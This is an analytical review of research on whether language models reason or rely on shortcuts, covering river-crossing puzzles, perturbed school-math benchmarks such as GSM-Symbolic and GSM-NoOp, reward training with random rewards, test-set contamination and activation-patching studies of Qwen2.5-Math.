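The revised Apple paper removes the word "minimum" from both printed prompts, but its main text still describes the goal of Blocks World as using the fewest moves. If the reported scores come from the earlier wording, the correction doesn't change them. Rerunning Blocks World with both wordings would show whether the instruction affected the scores.

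### How rare the solutions are

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the difficulty of their hardest cases to a scarcity of solutions. They compare five pairs in a boat for three to a phase transition, a region between easy and impossible problems where search tends to be hardest. They describe puzzles with more than five pairs and the same boat as having a broader range of solutions, but by their own solvability rule those puzzles have none. They probably mean the puzzles with a four-seat boat.

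Counting solutions is a poor way to measure scarcity. Spahn and Zeilberger (2022) point out in *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* that a standard path-finding algorithm quickly finds one solution, although exponentially many exist. Missionaries and cannibals is a looser version of the puzzle, in which only the numbers on each bank matter. Efimova counts four shortest solutions for three missionaries and three cannibals, but 486 for three couples. This doesn't make the couples puzzle a hundred times easier, since the difference arises mostly because swapping the couples' names counts as a new solution.

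A better explanation for the trouble with five pairs is that every solution must go through the same sequence of moves. The steps behind the limit of five allow no alternatives at this size. Three actors must be waiting on the far bank, their three agents must join them, one pair must return, and the last three agents must cross together. A solver that enters the middle stage any other way can make legal trips indefinitely, but it must backtrack before it can finish. Four pairs allow slightly more freedom. This agrees with where Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled, though one model with ten trials per case is only suggestive evidence.

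*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* states that River Crossing requires a search-based approach. That is a fair description when the boat seats two or three, but the paper also includes puzzles with a four-seat boat, at every size up to ten pairs, which the ferry strategy solves without search. If a benchmark combines both kinds into one River Crossing score, it would be hard to tell whether a model had improved at searching.

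### Familiarity from training

Shojaee and colleagues think a puzzle's difficulty for a model depends mostly on the solutions the model learned in training, and less on any of these measures.

Their guess that River Crossing solutions are scarce on the web is more plausible for five pairs than for three. The puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat is Alcuin's original problem, and Efimova notes that researchers have used it and its missionary version to illustrate methods of artificial intelligence since the early 1960s. A model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen it solved many times, though usually with couples or missionaries instead of actors and agents. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed because it did not recall a solution, the more likely reason is that it did not connect the reworded puzzle with the versions it had seen.

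Familiarity can also cause errors. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered a river puzzle in which four people and their supplies, 290 kg in total, have to cross in a boat that carries 100 kg. The new boat carries 300 kg, so everyone can cross in one trip. Claude 3.5, an ordinary model without extended reasoning, added up the weights correctly and noted that they were within the limit, but then claimed that the group could not cross all at once and proposed five trips, with people rowing back. The new puzzle is trivial by any formal measure, and the most plausible source of the error is its resemblance to harder ones.

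A similar confusion might explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions for three pairs stopped being valid at about the fifth trip. In the usual solution to missionaries and cannibals, the first four trips carry only cannibals, who correspond to actors, and it doesn't matter which ones go. On the fifth trip two agents cross, and they have to be the agents of the two actors already on the far bank. A solver that remembered how many of each type cross but ignored which individuals they were would usually go wrong there. The saved answers could test this guess. If it is right, many of the failed fifth trips should carry two agents, but the wrong two.

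## Altered mathematics problems

Claude 3.5 proposed five trips for a boat that could carry everyone at once, most likely because the question resembled a harder one. Researchers look for such errors more systematically by making controlled changes to school mathematics problems that models usually solve, then comparing the scores before and after. A set of problems altered this way is called a perturbed benchmark.

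Some alterations, such as changing Oliver to Sofia, changing 44 kiwis to 47, or adding an irrelevant sentence, do not change the right method, so a sound solver should do as well as before. Others change a condition that the usual method depends on, so a sound solver has to do something different.

A solver that uses a heuristic shortcut can often still succeed after harmless changes, because the cue it relies on is still in the question. When a condition is altered, the same shortcut leads to a predictable wrong answer, the one that was right for the familiar problem. Finding that answer repeatedly is good evidence of a shortcut, whereas a lower score after harmless changes may only mean that the arithmetic got harder or the wording less clear. Altered conditions therefore test for shortcuts more directly, but the critics' best-known results come from harmless changes.

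### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 randomly chosen questions from the GSM8K test set into templates. They replaced the names and numbers with variables, gave each variable a range, and added conditions, for example that a division must give a whole number. They then used a program to generate 50 versions of each template, or 5,000 questions in total. They read ten samples per template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

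They tested 25 models, including two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Each question came after eight worked examples. They also made versions of the questions with one or two extra clauses that affect the answer, and a version called GSM-NoOp with an added clause that doesn't affect it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One more relevant clause | Two more relevant clauses | An irrelevant clause |
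|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

When the names and numbers in the questions were changed, the average score fell for 22 of the 25 models, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some test questions had leaked into the training data, and that the models match a question to similar solution steps they have seen. The results for the two reasoning models give little support to this explanation. o1-preview lost about three points and o1-mini gained one or two, and each point on the original 100-question set is a single question.

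The count of 22 models also overstates the evidence. All 25 models answered the same 100 original questions, so if the variants happened to be slightly harder, nearly every score would fall together. Some of the rows may not be separate measurements, because in five pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, both models have exactly the same average and spread on the variants. The largest drop, from 50.0% to 25.6% for Gemma-7b, comes from one of these pairs.

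Mirzadeh and colleagues were also struck by how much scores varied between the 50 sets of questions. Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. This gap is no more surprising than the standard deviation across its sets, which was 3 points. With that standard deviation, the highest and lowest of 50 draws from a normal distribution are typically about 13 points apart.

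Mirzadeh and colleagues checked significance with a test that treats the score on the original 100 questions as exact. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected to this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post on the ICLR conference's blog. A model that gets 87 of 100 questions right could easily have got 84 or 90 on another 100 equally hard ones, and a comparison has to allow for that. In the published version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a student who understands a question will get it right every time, whatever names it uses, so variation in a model's score is evidence that it doesn't understand the questions.

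This reply makes sense when only the names in a problem change, since that adds no work. But it sets a very high standard, as the paper partly acknowledges by noting that people show some variation too. It also changes the claim, because a model that sometimes fails a question it usually solves is less reliable than the ideal student but isn't necessarily matching patterns.

### A re-evaluation of the statistics

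Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again on the original questions and the variants, and analysed the answers with a method that takes the templates into account. Fifty variants of one question are not fifty independent pieces of evidence, since a model that finds the question hard will tend to fail many of them. For each language model, they fitted the equation

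log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *u*<sub>*j*</sub> + *bV*

where *p* is the probability of a correct answer and *V* is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. The term *u*<sub>*j*</sub> lets template *j* have its own difficulty, and *b* is the effect of being a variant. If *b* is negative, the model does worse on variants of a question than on the question itself.

To test how far chance could explain the estimate of *b*, they refitted the equation 2,000 times, each time on 100 templates drawn at random with repeats allowed. They called an effect significant if fewer than 2.5% of these estimates had the opposite sign from the original.

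Eight of the 20 models showed a significant effect. This count is not corrected for multiple testing, and 20 tests at this threshold would likely produce one false positive even if the variants made no difference.

They then compared the whole numbers written as digits in the questions and found that the variants tend to contain larger ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was 0.12, which means that the share of numbers at or below any given value differs between the two sets by at most 12 percentage points.

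Mirzadeh and colleagues had concluded that the range of numbers does not increase significantly. However, they counted the digits in final and intermediate answers, and they reported more three-digit answers among the variants, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

Długosz and colleagues measured the burden of large numbers by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a question. A question with 44 and 58 scores 3.4, and one with 440 and 580 scores 5.4. When they added this measure to the equation, the effect of being a variant stopped being significant in four of the eight models. Four of the 20 models therefore still had a fall in the original test format that number size did not explain.

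A rough calculation suggests that harder arithmetic explains only part of the fall. Mirzadeh and colleagues extracted the equations from Gemma2-9b-it's answers. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a question takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the reported score fell by 8.

Długosz and colleagues also tested the eight models with four rewritten prompts. Two reworded the worked examples in plain prose, and two asked for a Python function, which an interpreter ran so that the model did no arithmetic. Five of the eight models showed no significant effect with any of the new prompts. Microsoft's phi-2 still showed the effect with the prose prompts but not with the code prompts, which suggests that its trouble was with arithmetic. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers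 found no explanation except patterns learned from training data.

This convincingly challenges the claim that models in general do much worse when the numbers change. It doesn't show that the effect is absent in the other twelve models, because 100 original questions are too few to reliably detect a drop of two or three points. A model that stops failing when someone rephrases its worked examples is also hardly reasoning soundly, and the authors acknowledge that extreme sensitivity to format could produce the same result.

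The re-evaluation is also limited to open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so it does not include o1-preview, o1-mini or any other reasoning model. It leaves out the questions with extra clauses, where the largest drops occurred.

*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 configurations of newer models from several companies on the same 5,000 GSM-Symbolic questions and found that accuracy was on average 2.4 points lower than on GSM8K. OpenAI's o3 lost 2.2 points, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort lost 1.3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.9. GPT-5.1 lost 5.2 points at medium effort but only 2.2 at minimal effort, so reasoning for longer did not prevent the drop. The comparison does not correct for the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic, and for most of these models the drop is small enough that the numbers could account for much of it.

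### An irrelevant sentence

The drops in accuracy of up to 65 points that critics quote most often come from GSM-NoOp. In one of its questions, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

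This test falls somewhere between the two kinds of change. The right answer stays the same, but a solver that turns every number into an operation will produce a particular wrong answer, so the error is more informative than a lower score. Mirzadeh and colleagues found the same habit elsewhere, with models tending to treat any mention of a discount as a multiplication, whatever the context.

Phi-3-mini's score fell the most. The reasoning models lost less, but o1-preview still scored about 15 points lower than on the ordinary variants, and o1-mini about 28 points lower. In one question, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and some paper for $19. He has to work out what he should pay now, and the question mentions that prices were 10% cheaper last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off every price and answered $261.90.

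#### Were the clauses really irrelevant?

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people usually mention things for a reason, so if someone writes that five kiwis were smaller than average and then asks for a total, a cooperative reader may suspect that the small ones don't count. The post also reports a test of this argument.

Apple did not release GSM-NoOp, so the retest used new clauses. For each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause meant to be irrelevant, and 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant or whether a reasonable person might take it into account, and only 117 passed.

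With all 945 clauses, scores fell about as much as in the original paper. With the 117 that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. One clause that passed mentions a 15% discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a question about a smaller purchase. One that failed adds that some of a player's three-point baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers, which changes the player's point total.

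GPT-4o is the important case because its accuracy fell by more than 30 points on the original GSM-NoOp. If it ignores a discount that doesn't apply but uses a corrected score, it is responding to what the clause means, and unclear questions probably caused much of the original drop.

The audit may also have made the test easier. The 12% of clauses it kept are those that a strong model finds obviously irrelevant, and other strong models are likely to find them easy too. For example, GPT-5.5 rejected a remark that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before. This remark is very similar to the price clause in Liam's problem, where the word "now" makes clear that the earlier price is irrelevant. The worry is less serious because a second, more lenient audit by Claude Opus kept 36% of the clauses, and the falls were still indistinguishable from zero. Human judges would be better still, since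 the two auditors often disagreed.

An experiment in the original paper indicates that ambiguity can't be the whole explanation for small models. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the usual eight worked examples with eight whose questions each contained an irrelevant clause and whose solutions ignored it. A reader who was unsure whether to count the small kiwis could have learned from these examples that such remarks don't matter. Llama3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

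#### Graded alterations

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic with increasing severity. Some versions reworded the question, some added irrelevant sentences or padding, and some appended instructions that conflicted with the task. Automatic checks removed alterations that changed the meaning or the numbers, leaving 4,473 of 5,673. The study tested four models, the newest from 2025, including o4-mini, which OpenAI trained for reasoning.

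The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with more weight on questions whose text changed more. The first column shows unweighted accuracy on the unaltered questions.

| Model | Unaltered | Reworded | Irrelevant sentences | Padding | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 99.0 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 93.4 | 74.0 |
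| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 68.3 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| phi4-mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 56.1 |

Irrelevant sentences lowered o4-mini's score by about one point and GPT-4o-mini's by about 20, but did not lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's. This supports the retest, because the stronger models were almost unaffected once a check on meaning had removed the doubtful sentences. GPT-4o-mini's result shows that clear wording does not prevent a drop in every model. Resistance to irrelevant sentences does not simply follow overall ability, since the score of Phi4-mini, the weakest model, did not fall.

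Every altered question keeps its original numbers, and therefore its original answer, which weakens the design. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and a model that had memorised an answer would still get the question right however many sentences Golsefid added. These scores are therefore less reassuring than they would be with new numbers.

Every model scored lower on questions with conflicting instructions than on the unaltered questions, but adding an instruction to ignore the question tests whether a model follows its user's instructions more than whether it can do mathematics.

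#### New stories around the same sum

Singh and colleagues rewrote the story of each question but kept its numbers and answer, turning a problem about a plague, for example, into one about a rumour or a fire. Human reviewers checked every published question. On average, accuracy was 4.0 points lower than on GSM8K, and reasoning models did only slightly better than other models. When the researchers rewrote the stories of GSM-Symbolic questions, which already had new numbers, the drop was 8.3 points.

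These drops are hard to interpret because the selection process favored questions that models disagreed on. The authors tested each candidate question on three older models. They kept every question on which the three disagreed, but kept the others only if their wording was neither too close to the original nor too far from it. Questions that models disagree on are harder and less clear on average, so some of the drop comes from the filter. The relative drop reached about 28% with the strictest setting.

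Singh and colleagues list one ambiguous question as a case where indirect wording makes models lose track of a constraint. In it, Priya "spent $1100" on fruit baskets at 25 cents each and vegetable baskets at a dollar each, bought four fruit baskets, and ended up with 1% of her money as change. The intended answer is 1,088 vegetable baskets, which assumes she handed over $1,100 and got $11 back. Someone who takes "spent" literally will subtract only the dollar for the fruit and answer 1,099. Some of the models may have read it that way.

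Other failures in their analysis look more like shortcuts. One question asked about spoons for setting a dinner table when some had already been used for cooking, and models counted the used spoons as available. The authors attribute errors like this to small cues that lead a model to the wrong solution template. They also saw identical errors in repeated runs at temperature zero, but a model will repeat its output at that setting whatever caused the error.

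### Conditions that change the answer

GSM-Symbolic also contains changes that matter, in the versions with extra relevant clauses. One question concerns a phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. The harder version reads, in full:

A hotel phone costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes, $0.50 a minute from then until 25 minutes into the call, and $0.30 a minute after that. Bills over $10 get 25% off. What does a 60-minute call cost?

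The three stretches cost $6, $7.50 and $10.50, for a total of $24, and the discount reduces the bill to $18. A solver that recognised the familiar problem and reused its solution would answer $31. One that noticed the third price but missed the discount would answer $24. Readers can tell from each wrong answer which condition the solver ignored, which they can't do when only the names in a question have been changed.

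o1-preview scored 95.4% with one extra clause and 94.0% with two, no worse than its 92.7% on the ordinary variants. This is probably the strongest result for reasoning models in the study, and the critics seldom mention it. If o1-preview had mostly replayed the solutions to familiar questions, it would have failed most of these. o1-mini and GPT-4o held up with one extra clause and lost five to seven points with two.

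The smaller models fared much worse. Gemma2-27b-it fell from 88.3% to 80.7% and then to 63.4%. If each extra clause had lowered accuracy by the same proportion, the last score would have been about 74%. Mirzadeh and colleagues take the accelerating fall as a sign that the models do not reason formally, but they also note that an added clause doesn't always add exactly one step. In the phone question, the discount depends on a total that the solver must work out first, which is harder than adding another price.

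Harder arithmetic is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy when two clauses are added to a question. Gemma2-9b-it got 97.1% of the equations it wrote for these questions right. At that rate, it should have solved about 75% of the questions even if each took ten calculations and any error made the final answer wrong, but its reported score is 41.8%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra clause, made from separate templates. The model improved slightly on questions with one extra clause but got worse on questions with two. A model that had learned to take each condition in turn should have improved on both. This is some of the paper's better evidence that models rely on learned patterns, though it comes from one small model that does not write out long reasoning.

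The wrong answers could show whether a model ignored the extra clause or tried to apply it and failed. Since each template includes a way to calculate its answer, the experimenters could also calculate the answer without the clause and count how often a failing model gave exactly that number. Mirzadeh and colleagues published overall scores, which don't distinguish the two kinds of failure.

School arithmetic also has few methods that a small change to the problem can break, while competition problems have more. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) pairs simple alterations of competition problems with hard alterations, and Golsefid discusses it as one of the closest earlier designs.

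#### Answers to the original question

The clearest sign of a shortcut would be a model that gives the old answer to a changed question. During quality checks, Singh and colleagues found some rewritten questions whose numbers had changed, making the recorded answer wrong, but models still gave that answer. They suspect memorisation, which is a contamination problem. Because they found these cases by accident, the cases don't show how common such recall is.

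In some of these cases, the model may have treated the change as a typing error. That is a reasonable guess when someone sends a well-known problem with one number changed, and a helpful solver might answer the question the person probably meant to ask. Models do sometimes flag possible typing errors, as one did on the two-disk Tower of Hanoi in the Apple study.

A solver that suspects a typing error in the problem can mention it or answer both versions. A solver that does neither seems more likely to have missed the change, although this doesn't prove it. The typing-error explanation doesn't work for the boat puzzle, because Claude 3.5 acknowledged the new weight limit before it proposed the extra trips.

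#### Premises that cannot be true

Golsefid's most striking result comes from questions that had no valid answer. Her generator rewrote questions from the same 100 problems in five ways: some left out a necessary fact, some cited invented evidence, some asked for a value that nobody could know yet, some named something that doesn't exist, and some rested on an impossible premise. A problem about someone who works 30 hours a day, for example, would have an impossible premise. The correct response was to refuse or point out the flaw.

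The four models flagged missing information in 92–95% of cases and flagged invented evidence in 78–90%. o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini flagged impossible premises in only 7–8% of cases, and in the rest they typically did the arithmetic and returned a number. Reasoning training did not help here, since o4-mini did no better than GPT-4o-mini.

A word problem that describes an impossible situation, such as a 30-hour day, is close to an altered-condition test. A solver that checks whether the situation makes sense should stop instead of calculating. Recognising a word problem and combining its numbers works on nearly every school problem, but a solver that relies only on this shortcut will confidently answer the impossible one too.

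But the models may also have recognized that the premise was impossible and gone along with it. Mathematics problems often contain implausible details, such as a person buying hundreds of melons, and a pupil who objects to all of them will do poorly in an exam. The prompt also encouraged a numerical answer by telling each model to return one in a machine-readable format. The format alone can't explain the result, since the same models declined to give a number when information was missing. However, missing information prevents the calculation and an impossible premise does not, so the models may have responded only to whether they could do the calculation.

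The models generally carried the impossible "30 hours" through to the end, so they probably did not take it for a typing error. A solver that did would look for a sensible number or ask about it.

The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. The test had 389 unanswerable questions of five kinds, or about 78 of each if they were evenly spread. GPT-4o-mini, one of the tested models, graded the responses, and no human checked its grades. Phi4-mini, the weakest model on ordinary questions, flagged 47% of the impossible premises, far more than the others. It may have been more willing to object, or the grader may have graded muddled answers too leniently. Repeating the test with a warning that some questions might be impossible would show whether the stronger models can detect such premises when they have a reason to look.

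## Reward training, stored answers and learned loopholes

Tests on altered problems measure finished models, so they can't show whether a habit such as calculating with a 30-hour day came from reward training or was already in the base model. Researchers can learn more by comparing a model before and after training, or by changing what the training rewards. Most of these experiments use open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, because outsiders can't retrain the commercial ones.

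### What training adds to the base model

How far base models catch up with their reward-trained versions is easiest to measure in Yue and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba. They trained it with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, then tested it on 821 new problems from the same collection and on MATH-500. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved at least once.

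| Training | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries | MATH-500, 1 try | MATH-500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the model solved about two and a half times as many new problems as the base model on one try, but the base model matched it with 256 tries. Further training raised the one-try score a little and lowered the 256-try score by more than four points.

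The evidence that base models catch up with trained models is stronger than the evidence that they overtake them. Yue and colleagues write that base models consistently pass the trained ones, but their comparison of six training algorithms is more mixed. With 256 tries, three of the six trained models did slightly better than the base model on the new problems. All six did slightly better on MATH-500, where the base model scored 96%, leaving little room for improvement.

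The trained models mostly solved problems that the base models could also solve. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its base model could also solve 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues also had the trained model answer two AIME problems 16 times each and measured the perplexity of its answers under the base model. Perplexity shows how predictable a text is to a model. The answers were about as predictable to the base model as its own most typical answers. This suggests that training made the model repeat solutions it already tended to write, though two problems are a small sample.

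At the largest numbers of tries, a model could get questions right by lucky guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right answer. To limit lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed the questions that the base model could occasionally answer without showing any working. The curves looked much the same on the remaining 18 of 30 questions. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess will almost never pass a set of tests.

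### Is reliability a new ability?

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training doesn't give models new reasoning abilities, but reliably picking the right path is arguably an ability itself. A student who solves a type of problem one time in four is better at it than one who solves it one time in ten, even if both would eventually succeed. A student given 256 attempts also needs someone to identify the correct one.

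The relative difference grows when a task has several parts. If a task required correct answers to three problems as hard as those in MATH-500, then at the one-try rates in the table, the base model would finish it about 4% of the time and the model with 450 steps of training about 44%. This is a large gain if reasoning is defined as a dependable procedure.

Yue and colleagues concede that with enough tries even random tokens would produce a correct solution. A solution can therefore be "already in" the base model to a greater or lesser degree, and 256 tries is an arbitrary cutoff.

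The finding is fairly neutral in the dispute about shortcuts, because training reinforces whatever produced the base model's occasional right answers, whether a sound method or a crude pattern. It does suggest that many of a trained model's errors began before the reward training. Yue and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the size of the space of possible texts. Almost any text far from the base model's habits is nonsense and earns no reward, so training rarely gets the chance to reinforce a new method.

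By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, a method called distillation, beat its base model at every number of tries tested. But R1 itself got much of its skill from reward training, on a far larger model and at a far larger scale. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more reward training could eventually take a model past its base.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can incentivize reasoning capacity if the training uses a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier to harder problems. This might work because easier problems on the way to a hard one would supply some right answers for GRPO to reinforce.

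Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found evidence against a fixed ceiling. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they report that training with correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B past the base model's ceiling on long arithmetic expressions. However, they estimate a model's ceiling by its score with 16 tries, and Yue and colleagues often saw the base model catch up only after tens or hundreds of tries.

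### Gains from random rewards

If reward training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the rewards may not have to be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested an extreme case by rewarding answers at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics version of Alibaba's Qwen model, gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with rewards for correct answers. In the first version of their abstract, Shao and colleagues also report a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers.

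Shao and colleagues trace the gain from training with random rewards to GRPO's cap on how much each update can change a token's probability. Without the cap, random rewards should have no effect, because a good answer is as likely to earn a point as not, so the increases and decreases in any token's probability should cancel out.

The cap in GRPO's formula can favour habits the model already has. It applies to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If the cap is 20% in either direction, a token that starts at 30% can reach it at 24% or 36%. A token that starts at 90% can reach the lower cap, at 72%, but not the upper one, which would be 108%. Beyond a cap, only pushes back towards the old probability have an effect. A common token that drifts below the lower cap therefore gets pulled back up, but no matching force pulls it down when it drifts up.

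In Qwen2.5-Math, one such common habit is to write out the solution as a Python program without running it. During training with false rewards, the share of such answers rose from 65% to over 90%, and the score rose too because these models do better when they answer this way. According to a plain-language summary published with *Spurious Rewards* at the 2026 ICML conference, this kind of improvement can happen without teaching the model any new reasoning skills. False rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2.

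Some of the gain may come from an unfairly low starting score. Chat systems wrap each question in a template, which is a fixed set of markers showing where the user's turn begins and ends. Base models have not learned to expect these markers, and Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse with the template than without it. They conclude that the apparent gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B come largely from the model getting used to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related complaint in a review of several reinforcement-learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues. They compared the papers' starting scores with official or standardised ones, and argue that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training.

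### Test questions in the training data

Wu and colleagues think the main cause is contamination. They gave models the beginning of a test question and checked whether the models could supply the rest. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, about when 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question.

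The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word from the first 60% of the text.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is very strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained much of MATH-500. Qwen is unlikely to be simply better at guessing how a question ends, because it scored zero on the two tests from 2025, which are newer than the model.

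Contamination may also help base models catch up in the comparison by Yue and colleagues, but it probably isn't the main reason. They used Qwen models and the 2024 AIME problems, and a base model that has stored an answer has more chances to recall it in 1,024 tries than in one. But they saw the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, in programming problems, and on Minerva, where Wu and colleagues found almost no sign of stored questions.

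Wu and colleagues tested whether memorized answers explain the gains from random rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on arithmetic expressions newly generated by a program, which could not have been in any model's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

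They argue that this rules out the alternative explanation that Qwen is so strong at mathematics that even noisy training helps it. The argument has a gap, because arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more than being new. Competition problems let a model choose between styles of solution, and random training might help by making it settle on its best one. A long sum offers much less choice.

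*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives some evidence that contamination is not the full explanation. The researchers trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens, with or without an opening instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Results differed sharply between the two kinds of prompt, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Random tokens can't trigger recall of a stored question, so the difference must come from the instruction. The paper concludes that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

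*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward checks, describes the question as open. Alongside the explanations based on the cap and on contamination, it presents a third: the cap's effect is too small to matter, and strong models from other families also gain from random rewards. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, as the contamination theory predicts. The review also warns that tests released before the model can make any reward look useful.

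### Layers 18 to 20

If Qwen2.5-Math had already stored the answers, contamination alone doesn't explain why it didn't give them before it was trained on false rewards. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that this training activates a route inside the network that retrieves stored answers. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the version that Shao and colleagues had trained on false rewards. They focused on questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which they call leaked, and compared these with questions it got right both times.

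As training with incorrect rewards went on, Qwen's perplexity, which measures how hard text is for a model to predict, fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 questions but rose on the full text of the problems. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model was getting worse at language in general and better at jumping from a question to its stored answer. On LiveMathBench, which is too new for Qwen to have stored, the answers stayed hard to predict. In Llama and OLMo, perplexity rose on both the answers and the full text.

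They then used activation patching to find where the change happens. They copied activations from the falsely trained model into the original, layer by layer, and measured how much of the accuracy gain transferred. Copying from the MLPs, the parts of a layer that researchers often regard as the network's store of facts, worked much better than copying from the attention parts. Copying MLP activations worked well up to layer 20 of 28, then suddenly failed at layer 21.

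From this they concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer. They call the layers from 21 onwards adapters, which reshape later processing to fit the retrieved answer. In another test, they replaced parts of each layer's weights and measured how much the output changed. The effect peaked around layers 21 and 22 for two of the three parts. Llama showed no such peak.

The patching result is less specific to layers 18 to 20 than the label suggests, because copying also worked well in the early layers. Layers 18 to 20 stand out mainly because they come just before the effect of copying drops. Yan and colleagues single them out using other measurements, such as where the activations for leaked questions and for the others diverge fastest. But questions that a model used to get wrong are also harder on average than ones it always got right, which might be why the activations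 differ.

#### Resetting the layers

A more direct test was to put the original weights back into the MLPs of some layers and measure how much accuracy fell. The table gives accuracy on the leaked questions.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
| Trained on false rewards | 98% | 88% |
| Same, with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Same, with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |

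Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath, more than resetting the two layers after them. Accuracy on the questions the model had always solved barely changed. This is good evidence that these layers matter for the gain, but they don't account for all of it. When Yan and colleagues kept the new weights only in layers 18 to 22 and reset everything else, the model scored 46% on MinervaMath, below the original model's 50%.

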